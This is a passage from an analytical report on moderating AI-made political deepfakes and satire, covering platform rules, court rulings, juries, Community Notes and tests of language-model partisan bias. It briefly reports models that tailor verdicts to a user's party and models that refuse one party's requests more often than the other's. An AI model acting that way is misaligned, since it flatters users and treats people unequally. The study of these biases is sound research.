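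Partisan identity affects judgments of some clips but probably not of many others. Nearly all likely voters in the consultants' poll rejected a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and few people of either party would mistake Darth Vader for a real candidate. Jungherr and colleagues found a double standard of only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. No study has yet varied the target's party in satirical AI clips, so it is unknown how much identity affects whether people judge a clip to be satire. The safest claim is that identity matters most for ambiguous clips, such as the Talarico ad, which a fair-minded person could judge either way and which are also the clips that reach the news.

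Moderators would face partisan complaints even if everyone agreed on which clips were satire, because they would still have to choose between the parties' preferences about what to remove. Democrats were about 35 points more willing than Republicans to remove the headlines that Appel and colleagues tested, none of which contained jokes.

One objection to the last step, from disagreement to the appearance of bias, is that people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Ossoff never said that he had only seen a farm on Instagram, and a researcher could show the ad to a sample of viewers to find out whether it would fool a third of them. This objection is correct, and it gives moderators a good reason to test how people understand a clip instead of relying on their own sense of humor. But a correct verdict can still look partisan to someone who has not seen the test.

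The other objection is that people can think a verdict is mistaken without thinking it is biased. The 2022 experiment suggests that many people go further, since they viewed the decision-maker's authority less favorably when they disliked the decision. But "whoever decides" is too strong, because participants did not treat all four decision-makers alike.

### Platform rules in 2026

The four largest platforms for political video all restrict deceptive AI content but apply different tests. The table uses Meta's *Misinformation* page, X's rule, YouTube's help pages *Disclosing use of GenAI content* and *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, and TikTok's guidelines as quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of platform terms.

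| Platform | What it prohibits | What it labels | Where satire comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Falsehoods likely to cause imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting | Realistic altered media with a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on an important matter | The policy describes humour and satire as harmless uses of false statements |
| X | Altered media shared as authentic that can cause "widespread confusion on public issues" or serious harm | Fake or edited visuals that "trick people", under a feature announced in January 2026 | Users may share altered media "in non-deceptive ways" |
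| YouTube | Repeated failure to disclose, which can lead to removal | Content that its creator discloses as altered, with a more prominent label possible for elections | YouTube considers it when someone asks for the removal of a fake of themselves |
| TikTok | AI content that misleads about matters of public importance or harms individuals | AI content that realistically depicts people or scenes | The test is whether the content misleads |

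Some of these rules have changed recently or remain vague. Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the forerunner of X's rule, exempted memes and satire that caused no significant confusion. X now permits any non-deceptive sharing, so moderators no longer have to classify a post as a meme or satire, but they still have to decide whether it deceives. X says it may do nothing if it cannot tell. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) noted that the company had given few details about the new label. YouTube promised to consider whether a fake was "parody or satire" before removing it, according to an announcement quoted by Zenon, a writer for the software company Jasper.

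TikTok has gone furthest towards removal. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reports that the company says AI content can be harmful "even with labels". TikTok could therefore remove a campaign's fake even if the campaign had labeled it, while on Facebook the label would usually be the only penalty.

X has one AI rule that does not depend on any view about jokes. Since March 2026, it has suspended creators from its revenue-sharing program for 90 days if they post AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). The rule is easy to apply because it covers only one subject and only creators X pays.

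### The Oversight Board's decisions

Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on policy. The Board has generally preferred labeling manipulated media to removing it. In 2024 it reviewed a clip of Joe Biden putting an "I voted" sticker on his granddaughter, which a user had edited to look like inappropriate touching. AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024) reports that the Board let the clip stay up, because Meta's rule at the time covered only a narrow kind of fake, and urged Meta to change its approach. The Board later let a manipulated video of a protest supporting former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte stay up too, but said Meta should have given it a "High-Risk" label. In its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* decision, the Board overruled Meta for not applying such a label.

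On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two AI videos. One mocked a young Muslim campaigner. The other showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape, which she never said. Meta had left the second video up without a label. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta gave the same reason as in the Hungarian case, that the video seemed "intended for comedic effect".

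The Oversight Board removed the councillor video for hate speech, not deception. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority found that the video accused refugees as a whole group of sexual crimes, whereas Meta had read the accusation as a claim about some refugees. Without the hate speech, the majority would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label.

Other members disagreed with the ruling in different ways. Some thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views, not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. Some wanted a milder label. Others would have removed the video as misinformation, because the harm was grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice. All of them had the same file and the same rules. Their split shows that people can disagree about a political fake for reasons other than loyalty to an American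 party, and that expertise does not remove the disagreement. A critic of the ruling who favours tighter immigration control might suspect the Board of protecting a left-wing politician, but several members had also argued for leaving the video up.

The procedure before the ruling was much harder to defend. The councillor and another user both reported the video and appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. An automated decision also closed the report about the Magyar video. The Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two cases, to which Meta had 60 days to respond (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). People who lose a case have less reason to accept the procedure if nobody considered their side.

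### Court rulings on satire and disclaimers

The First Amendment restricts American governments, not private companies, so states have less freedom than Meta to require labels. The leading case concerns a mock campaign ad that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published in July 2024. In it, an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Gavin Newsom denounced the video and, that September, signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day.

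One of the laws, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates close to an election. Judge John Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The other, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. It exempted only satire that carried a large disclaimer. Mendez struck down that law on 29 August.

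Mendez's reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) bear on whether any official can apply a satire exemption fairly. California argued that the law did not cover parody because parody does not pretend to be an authentic record. Mendez replied that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies for real recordings, so the law did cover them. The disclaimer that would have protected them was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". A smaller disclaimer would not have saved the law, because the state would then have been requiring labels on jokes while leaving more harmful fakes unlabelled.

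Mendez also found the law too vague. It covered content "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's prospects, and he pointed out that a fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and offend everyone else. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. Mendez's reasoning points to the same weakness, a legal test whose result depends on who is watching, though it concerns harm rather than humor and is not a measurement of public opinion.

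California's law also punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, which Wack and colleagues call darkfakes, and not those that helped one, which they call glowfakes. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination.

Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in dealing with them. He suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote. Meta already removes such statements, which are easier to moderate because a voter's party has little bearing on whether they are true.

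The ruling stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people who sued, but not against others. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and the plaintiffs defended the decision on the platform law in a March 2026 brief. Kohls and a Minnesota legislator have challenged a similar law in that state, and a court has overturned Hawaii's.

### Equal rules and unequal penalties

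A moderator who applied one standard to everyone could still punish one party far more. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to have their accounts suspended, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. Trump supporters also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites.

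To check whether the difference came from biased judgments about which sites were untrustworthy, Mosleh and colleagues used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from groups made up only of Republicans. The difference remained with both sets of ratings. They found similar patterns in other data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

A modest difference in behavior can produce a large difference in suspensions, because platforms usually suspend people for repeated violations. Suppose that accounts on one side break a rule once a year on average, accounts on the other side break it twice, and the platform suspends anyone who reaches three violations. If violations happen at random, about 8% of the first group and 32% of the second will reach three. Twice the violations produces four times the suspensions. (The figures are invented, but the mechanism would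 apply to the Board's proposal of heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content.)

MIT Sloan (2024) concluded that unequal penalties are not evidence of biased policies. This is right in the sense that unequal penalties alone prove nothing, since neutral and biased enforcement could both produce them. It does not show that enforcement was neutral. Users who shared links to low-quality sites were more likely to be suspended, but this does not establish that Twitter suspended them for sharing those links.

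JD Vance has attributed the disparity to political bias. Reason, a libertarian magazine, thought the study cast doubt on his claim but expected its readers to object to the category of misinformation itself. That objection has some force, because a company chooses which falsehoods to police and could choose the ones that the other side tells more often. A panel of Republicans can confirm that a site is unreliable without agreeing that linking to it should be against the rules. Panelists may also rate a site poorly because they have never heard of it, which would disadvantage small conservative outlets.

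*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studies Community Notes, the program on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts. A correction counted only if raters who usually disagree with each other supported it. Republicans' posts were still flagged about twice as often as Democrats'. The volunteers chose which posts to examine, though, so a critic can say that they looked harder at Republicans.

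Republican sponsors supply most of the ads that use AI fakes, so when the parties disagree about which ones are deceptive, a platform can't give them both equal treatment and equal outcomes. Suppose ten clips are disputed, eight attacking Democrats and two attacking Republicans, and the party under attack always calls the clip deception while the other calls it satire. Removing all ten gives Republicans eight grievances and Democrats two, and leaving them all up does the reverse. To give each party five grievances, a moderator would have to remove some of the eight clips that attack Democrats and leave up the others, which means treating similar clips differently.

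### Labels and rules that ignore intent

Labelling clips instead of removing them leaves the poster's audience intact and gives the losing side less to resent. But the labelling experiments suggest that a plain "AI-generated" label, which avoids the dispute about satire, barely changes people's willingness to share. A warning that a clip could mislead has more effect but brings back that dispute.

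Rules that ignore intent replace the contested question with ones that have checkable answers, such as whether the video was realistic, whether the poster disclosed the use of AI, or whether the election is less than a month away. YouTube's disclosure rule works like this, and so does part of Meta's practice. Meta said the Magyar video needed no label partly because its user had posted it long before the April 2026 election. The fact-checkers' network objected that the danger to public debate does not start on a particular date.

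A rule that restricts realistic fakes regardless of intent will catch some harmless clips and miss some harmful ones. People who lose a decision can at least see that the rule did not depend on anyone's opinion of the joke. But someone still has to decide what counts as realistic, and the rule will still mostly affect the party that makes more fakes.

### Expert panels and juries

Participants in the 2022 experiment preferred experts, who offer knowledge and published reasons, but the two parties do not accept experts equally. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (*Perceived Legitimacy of Layperson and Expert Content Moderators*, 2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate hypothetical bodies that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Republicans considered experts less legitimate than Democrats did but still preferred them to a basic jury of ordinary users. Both parties rated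 juries as more legitimate when they were larger, when jurors had to know something about the news and when jurors discussed the case. The highest-rated juries scored about as well as experts.

A jury with equal numbers from each party can also cancel out mirror-image bias. In the earlier example, 70% of people call a clip deceptive when it attacks their own side and 40% do when it attacks the other. A jury made up entirely of Democrats would be much harder on clips that attack Democrats, but a balanced jury would average 55% whichever side the clip attacks.

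Partisan biases cancel out less well in any single case. With six Democrats and six Republicans voting independently, the chance of a majority for "deceptive" is about 53%. Two such juries judging the same clip would reach different verdicts about half the time, so the losing side could fairly blame chance, if not bias. Two juries of a thousand would almost always reach the same verdict, which is a practical reason to use larger juries, as Martel and colleagues' respondents preferred. Discussion among jurors might also help, or it might let the most confident juror decide.

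If Democrats simply want more content removed than Republicans do, a politically balanced jury won't resolve the disagreement. Its decisions will fall halfway between the two parties' preferences, and both parties may dislike the result.

### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, a version of which Meta has also adopted in the United States, leaves the decision to the users who rate the corrections. A simple vote would let the larger camp win, so the program looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. In the main version of the published scoring method, the computer fits this equation to all the ratings:

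rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

X's Community Notes algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, without asking about party. When raters on one side like a note and those on the other don't, the algorithm attributes the difference to viewpoint and counts only the remaining support as helpfulness. The note appears if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40.

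In a simplified example that ignores generosity and the corrections for small numbers, ninety left-leaning users and ten right-leaning ones rate two notes on the Collins ad, and the average rating across the site is 30. Each note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' average ratings, minus 30.

| Note | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Simple vote | Helpfulness | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
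| "This is a deceptive smear" | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50 − 30 = 20 | No |
| "AI made this video. Ossoff did not say these words" | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75 − 30 = 45 | Yes |

The accusation gets more votes, but the factual note is published. Adding raters on one side makes no difference, since nine hundred left-leaning raters with the same opinions would produce the same scores. This rule suits AI clips reasonably well, because people in both parties can often agree that a clip is fabricated while disagreeing about whether it is fair. The rule tends to publish notes about fabrication and leave out notes about fairness.

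Community Notes can fail to show any note when the parties also disagree about the facts. In this example, a note needs approval from at least 40% of right-leaning raters to appear, even if every left-leaning rater approves of it. A camp determined to protect its own side's video can therefore block every note on it, however accurate. A note also appears only after enough people have rated it, by which time a popular clip may have reached most of its audience. Mendez cited evidence from the plaintiffs' expert that Community Notes was already working as an alternative to censorship. It does avoid the charge that a company or a government picked the verdict, but it may leave the clips that divide people most without a note.

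## Language models as judges of political satire and deception

Unlike an expert panel, a language model can judge every disputed clip within seconds, and platforms increasingly use such models for moderation. A person who judges an attack on a Democrat and then the same attack on a Republican will remember the first, but researchers can avoid this problem with a model by starting a fresh conversation for each.

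### Judging content and producing it

A platform can ask a model to classify someone else's video, or a user can ask it to write a sketch mocking a senator. A model that is fair at one task may be unfair at the other. It might write equally cruel jokes about both parties but classify only the jokes about Democrats as deceptive. If its developer trained it to refuse all jokes about living politicians, it would treat the parties alike, but that wouldn't show how it would classify the sombrero video.

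Misclassifying political content probably does more damage than wrongly refusing to write it. If a model refuses a request, the person can write the joke themselves or try another model, but if a platform removes their video because a model flagged it, they lose the audience. Classification mistakes also repeat, because a platform that relies on a single model applies the same leaning to every clip, whereas Democrats and Republicans on a jury can offset one another's biases.

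Research has found fairly little party bias in what models write. Before Sweden's election in autumn 2026, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts, from analyses to social media posts, on 107 political issues. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the texts favoured no party and mostly fell near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

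But a model that is moderate about taxes can still criticise some leaders less than others. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports such a difference. This might be because people can criticise Western leaders freely, so models learn from far more criticism of them.

### How partisan judgments can enter a model

Developers often train or check a classifier on examples that people have labelled. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on how raters' beliefs and identities shape their labels. Combining the labels by majority vote can amplify this bias. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of each party's raters call an attack on their own side deceptive and 40% call an attack on the other side deceptive. If 70% of the raters are Democrats and the rest are Republicans,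 61% of all raters will call an attack on a Democrat deceptive, and 49% will say so of an attack on a Republican. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict will label the first attack "deceptive" and the second "not deceptive", so the model will learn opposite answers from a 12-point difference in opinion.

The text used to pretrain a model, before any training on labeled examples, can also bias it. Civelli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Feng and others, which found that models pick up measurable political leanings from this text and then treat content about different identity groups unequally.

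Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, showed that changing only the politician's name in a sentence can change how a language model judges its sentiment. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 political sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, how positive or negative each sentence was about the person named. They measured inconsistency with an entropy-based score, which is zero if a sentence gets the same judgment for every name and rises as the judgments vary more. Every model was inconsistent in every language. The models were biased towards politicians on the left and against those on the far right, and the larger models had stronger and more consistent biases.

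A model's judgments also depend on the policy it has to apply and on small changes in wording. In the Canadian election study, for example, the overlapping categories could have let the model's political leaning decide how it classified a mocking image. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models a political questionnaire in 14 languages and up to 300 variations of the set-up, and found that the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected where a model seemed to stand. The results of testing a moderation prompt in only one wording therefore reflect that wording as much as the model.

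Finally, a model may adjust its judgments to suit the user's party. For example, it might label the Talarico ad deceptive for Democrats and satire for Republicans, then do the reverse for an ad attacking a Republican. Averaged over equal numbers of users from each party, it would label each ad deceptive half the time. A test that ignored users' party would find no bias, although every answer was partisan.

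The closest published evidence on deference is in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). OpenAI wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. It had a model grade the answers for five kinds of bias, including "user escalation", in which an answer mirrors and amplifies the user's stance. OpenAI's models stayed close to neutral on mild questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. The difference between liberal and conservative questions is hard to interpret, because a question about "racist border militarization" may not be exactly as provocative as one about the country "being invaded".

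### Models given political personas

Civelli and colleagues tested more directly how a political outlook affects moderation. They had six openly available models each answer a 62-question political test as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they then used two selection methods, each keeping 400 of the most politically extreme personas. The models judged harmful content while playing those personas. One set of content was 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which the dataset's makers had labelled hateful.

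The table gives the share of posts flagged as hateful, with target effects calculated the same way as for people. The models are ordered by size, from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

| Model | Attacks on Democrats: left / right personas | Attacks on Republicans: left / right personas | Target effect, left personas | Target effect, right personas |
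|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% / 42% | 51% / 41% | 4 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% / 44% | 45% / 51% | 5 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65% / 49% | 56% / 68% | 9 | 19 |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing ones, whoever the target was. In the largest, the bias was nearly symmetrical, with personas on each side more likely to flag attacks on their own side.

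The posts attacking Republicans may have been nastier, so the 19 against 9 in the bottom row does not mean that right-wing personas are twice as biased. Adding the two effects together avoids this problem, and the sum rises from 3 points to 12 to 28 as the models get bigger. Size may not be the reason, since there are only three models from two families, but a larger model is plausibly better at playing any role, including a partisan one.

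An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed any of this. On a general set of 10,000 posts, the largest model was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and an average of 78.3% of the time with one.

By contrast, an earlier experiment by Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), reported in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, found no correlation between a persona's politics and a model's verdicts on hateful memes. That model was small, and the memes attack people mainly for things like race and religion, so a partisan role is less relevant to judging them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* also found that political role-play changed later judgments in ways that depended on the task and the dataset.

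Platform operators are unlikely to tell a model to think like an extreme partisan. The persona experiments show what a model can do when given such an instruction, but they provide little evidence about its leanings without one. The risk they show applies mainly to products that let users describe themselves, since a description of the user can work a little like a persona.

### Recognising a joke

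None of these experiments asked a model whether a political clip was a joke. The most relevant test here would ask current models to distinguish satire from deception with the target's party swapped, but no published study appears to have done this.

The meme results give a rough idea of how well models combine a picture with words, which is one part of the skill. Of the three image-reading models that Civelli and colleagues tested, the best classified 72% of 458 memes correctly, and one of the smaller ones flagged as few as 3% of them as hateful when playing a role. Those models are far behind the ones that companies offered by late 2026, so the results don't show what a current model can do.

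A model with better vision would still face other problems. Recognizing the joke in the Instagram line requires knowing that people mock senators for being out of touch. Recognizing that the Talarico ad is partly true requires knowing that he wrote the posts. Predicting whether the ad would fool people requires estimating how viewers will interpret it on phones, with the sound low and the label hidden. A model that detects every fake may still be bad at predicting what fools viewers, much as experts are bad at predicting what confuses beginners.

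### The paired test

To find out whether a model's verdict depends on the target's party, a researcher can write a scenario, make a second version in which only the party changes, and put each to the model in a separate conversation. Suppose the model must answer "satire" or "deceptive". A pair flips if the two answers differ. Let *a* be the number of pairs that the model calls deceptive only when the target is a Democrat, *b* the number it calls deceptive only when the target is a Republican, and *n* the number of pairs. Then:

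flip rate = (a + b) / n

net direction = (a − b) / n

The flip rate measures how often the party changes the answer at all. The net direction measures how far the changes favour one side. Here are two invented models, each tested on 200 pairs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive in both versions | 90 | 110 |
| Satire in both versions | 54 | 78 |
| Deceptive only when the target is a Democrat | 31 | 11 |
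| Deceptive only when the target is a Republican | 25 | 1 |
| Flip rate | 28% | 6% |
| Net direction | 3 points | 5 points |

Model A changes its answer in 56 pairs, with 31 changes favouring Democrats and 25 favouring Republicans. Because most of these changes cancel out, it calls 121 attacks on Democrats and 115 attacks on Republicans deceptive, and those totals alone make it look consistent. Model B changes its answer in only 12 pairs, but there is stronger evidence that it favours Democrats because 11 of the 12 changes go that way. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 25 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 1 about one time in 160.

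Flips that cancel out may be noise, because models often give different answers to the same question. A model that calls a clip deceptive 80% of the time, whoever the target is, will flip in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so Model A's 28% flip rate could have nothing to do with party. Researchers can test this by running each version several times and comparing the flips between versions with the flips between repeats of the same version.

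But the flips may also reflect two real biases of about equal size in opposite directions. Suppose half of Model A's pairs concern immigration and half abortion. On immigration, it flips 26 times against attacks on Democrats and 5 times against attacks on Republicans, and on abortion, 5 and 20 times. The totals are the 31 and 25 in the table. A Republican who posts a parody about the border still gets stricter treatment than a Democrat who does, and the opposite bias on abortion doesn't correct that. So a tester should report the net direction for each topic as well as overall.

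The same method works for testing how models write satire. The researcher asks for a sketch mocking a Democrat, then for the same sketch about a Republican, and records refusals, warnings and how sharp the jokes are. To test whether the model defers to the user's politics, the researcher keeps the clip the same and changes only the politics the user mentions.

### Why matched pairs are hard to build

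When an ad targets a real person, changing the target's party also changes facts that bear on whether the ad is deceptive. Talarico really wrote the posts in the ad against him. If a researcher replaces his name and face with a Republican senator's, the posts become fabricated, and a model is right to call that version more deceptive. Likewise, Ossoff really had voted to keep the government shut down. A model that treats the two versions alike in such cases ignores a relevant fact, so a perfect score on a test built this way would be a bad sign.

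Researchers could make the pairs equal by inventing politicians with only a party and a state, but this removes the faces, reputations and old stories through which bias might work. They could instead match a real politician with a rough equivalent from the other party, such as a Republican who also wrote embarrassing posts years ago. Partisans will disagree about what counts as equally embarrassing, so a panel with members from both parties could rate the pairs and discard the uneven ones. Voting records would help in finding politicians who are about equally far from the centre. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, use such records to place models and parties on one two-dimensional map, and a researcher could place individual politicians on a similar map.

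An easier check is to also swap names within a party. If replacing one Democrat with another flips 20% of verdicts and replacing a Democrat with a Republican flips 24%, most of the flips come from changing the individual rather than the party. Elbouanani and colleagues used a long list of names, which makes this comparison possible because each party has many politicians on the list and no single politician's reputation can dominate the results.

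### What the companies measure

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, is the evaluation closest to a paired test. Each pair of prompts asks for help on one topic from opposite sides, such as arguing for the Democratic and then the Republican approach to health care. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including requests for funny stories. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether both answers are equally helpful, thorough and well supported. It also records whether the answers mention opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

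Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, followed by xAI's Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), OpenAI's GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots, but included them for the other models.

Newer Claude models have done better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found it slightly more even-handed than its predecessor. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gave all three Claude 5.5 models a score of 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The article found no pair count or grader for the new result. If the set still had 1,350 pairs, about 14 would have failed, compared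 with roughly 70 or 80 a year earlier.

This score resembles one minus the flip rate, and Anthropic publishes no figure for the net direction of the failures. Claude Opus 4.1 would score 95% whether the 68 or so pairs it failed mostly disadvantaged one party or were split evenly between the two.

The score also depends on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The models were more consistent, but two models that learned from similar text could make the same errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Given this disagreement, the gap between 94% and 97% means little.

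The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own, and two graders from outside Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a model that scores 36 out of 36 could still be even-handed only about 90% of the time. The site also repeated a single request, for an email to a neighbour, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version in 7 of 10 tries and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. Chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, but one request can't show how common such cases are.

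OpenAI's own evaluation grades each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1 instead of scoring matched pairs, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics or social issues in a week before the midterms. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about one in 575 of the political ones, which is still a low rate. OpenAI's October 2026 election update refers to this evaluation but gives no newer scores.

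Both companies are testing how a model answers and writes, but neither has published a test of how it classifies other people's satire. A platform would also probably use a model differently than the companies did in their tests. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it uses in its own app, and notes that developers who build on Claude can give it other values. A moderation team that writes its own instructions can't assume that the 99% figure applies to them.

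### Rules on making political images

The companies' rules on producing political content barely address which politician is the target. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, explains that when a user asks for an image of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of a lifelike picture. OpenAI says this leaves room for "illustrations and social commentary", but its ban on election interference also applies to cartoons.

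Drawing a cartoon avoids the question of whether the user is joking, because nobody will mistake it for footage. But a cartoon Schumer could still make the same false claim about immigrants and health care as the fake Schumer in Trump's video.

OpenAI also forbids people to use its products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, including images and video, or to deceive others about whether AI made something. The Talarico ad would probably break the rule on campaign messaging if a campaign committee made it with OpenAI's tools, but a private user's single parody of him probably would not. The rule depends more on who is asking and how widely they plan to spread the result than on whether the result is satire, which makes it easier to apply evenly. Campaigns can still use another company's tools.

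Anthropic's approach to Claude relies more on trained habits. One trait it has used in training begins "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" and also rules out political ads and propaganda. Read strictly, this trait might rule out much satire too, but refusals count against a model in the evaluation, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused only 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 only 3%.

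### When people think the model is against them

Even a fair model loses influence if people believe it favours the other party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink national wealth. ChatGPT tried to change their minds with truthful arguments over three exchanges. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party. The strongest version of this message added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

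Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who read the strongest warning. That is 28% less, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The share who abandoned the misconception was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. A warning that mentioned bias without naming a party weakened the effect less than either partisan warning did, so suspecting that the AI belongs to the other side seems to matter more than suspecting that it is unreliable. The warnings affected Democrats and Republicans about equally.

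People who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more. This fits motivated reasoning, and it suggests that people might respond similarly when a model labels their party's video deceptive.

The warnings were about ChatGPT's sources and its owner, not its behavior in the conversation. A politician could make the same accusation against a model with a perfect score on every paired test. Still, ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect even after the strongest warning. But economists mostly agree on the subject it discussed, and no such consensus supports a model that tells a Republican the Collins ad isn't satire.

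### What a model should do when the parties disagree

Having a model predict what most people would say requires no theory of satire and would let a platform claim that the public had decided, but the model would copy the majority's biases and could amplify them. If the public were split evenly between the parties, the answers from the 2021 experiment on false headlines imply that 54.5% would support removing headlines that hurt Democrats and 49% would support removing those that hurt Republicans. A model that followed the majority would remove the first group and leave up the second because of a difference of 5 or 6 points. It would also copy attitudes that both parties share, such as a general dislike of AI in campaigns, and might condemn harmless parodies because they were made with AI.

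Applying stated criteria avoids this. The model can answer separately whether Ossoff said the words, whether he cast the vote, and whether a viewer on a phone would see the label. Anyone can check the answers, and a tester can run the paired test on the criteria. The best objection is that writing the criteria is a political act. A rule against realistic fakes mainly affects the party that makes more of them, and a question such as "would a reasonable viewer be fooled?" still relies on the model's own guess. Survey data on real viewers could replace that guess in important cases, though not for every clip.

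A model could instead describe how each side sees the clip. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, suggests that on a controversial topic a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from both sides. Under this standard, the model should choose an answer that 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans approve of over one that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of, although the average is the same. People can approve of how an answer treats their view without agreeing with the answer.

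This suits the question of whether the Talarico ad is fair much better than the question of whether Talarico spoke the invented lines. If one party's supporters refuse to accept that he didn't, a model aiming at equal approval would have to be vaguer about that fact. Telling people what their side thinks may also push them towards that view, as party endorsements did in Little and Nunnari's experiment.

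There is a respectable argument for a model declining to answer. Nobody elected it, it talks to millions of people, and a small political lean repeated that often could matter more than any columnist's. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day touched on politics, and that most people wanted information and didn't ask Claude to choose for them. Refusing to tell them whether a fake video is real helps whoever made it. On a platform, declining isn't neutral either, because the clip stays up. Refusals can also be politically uneven, as with the email to a neighbour.

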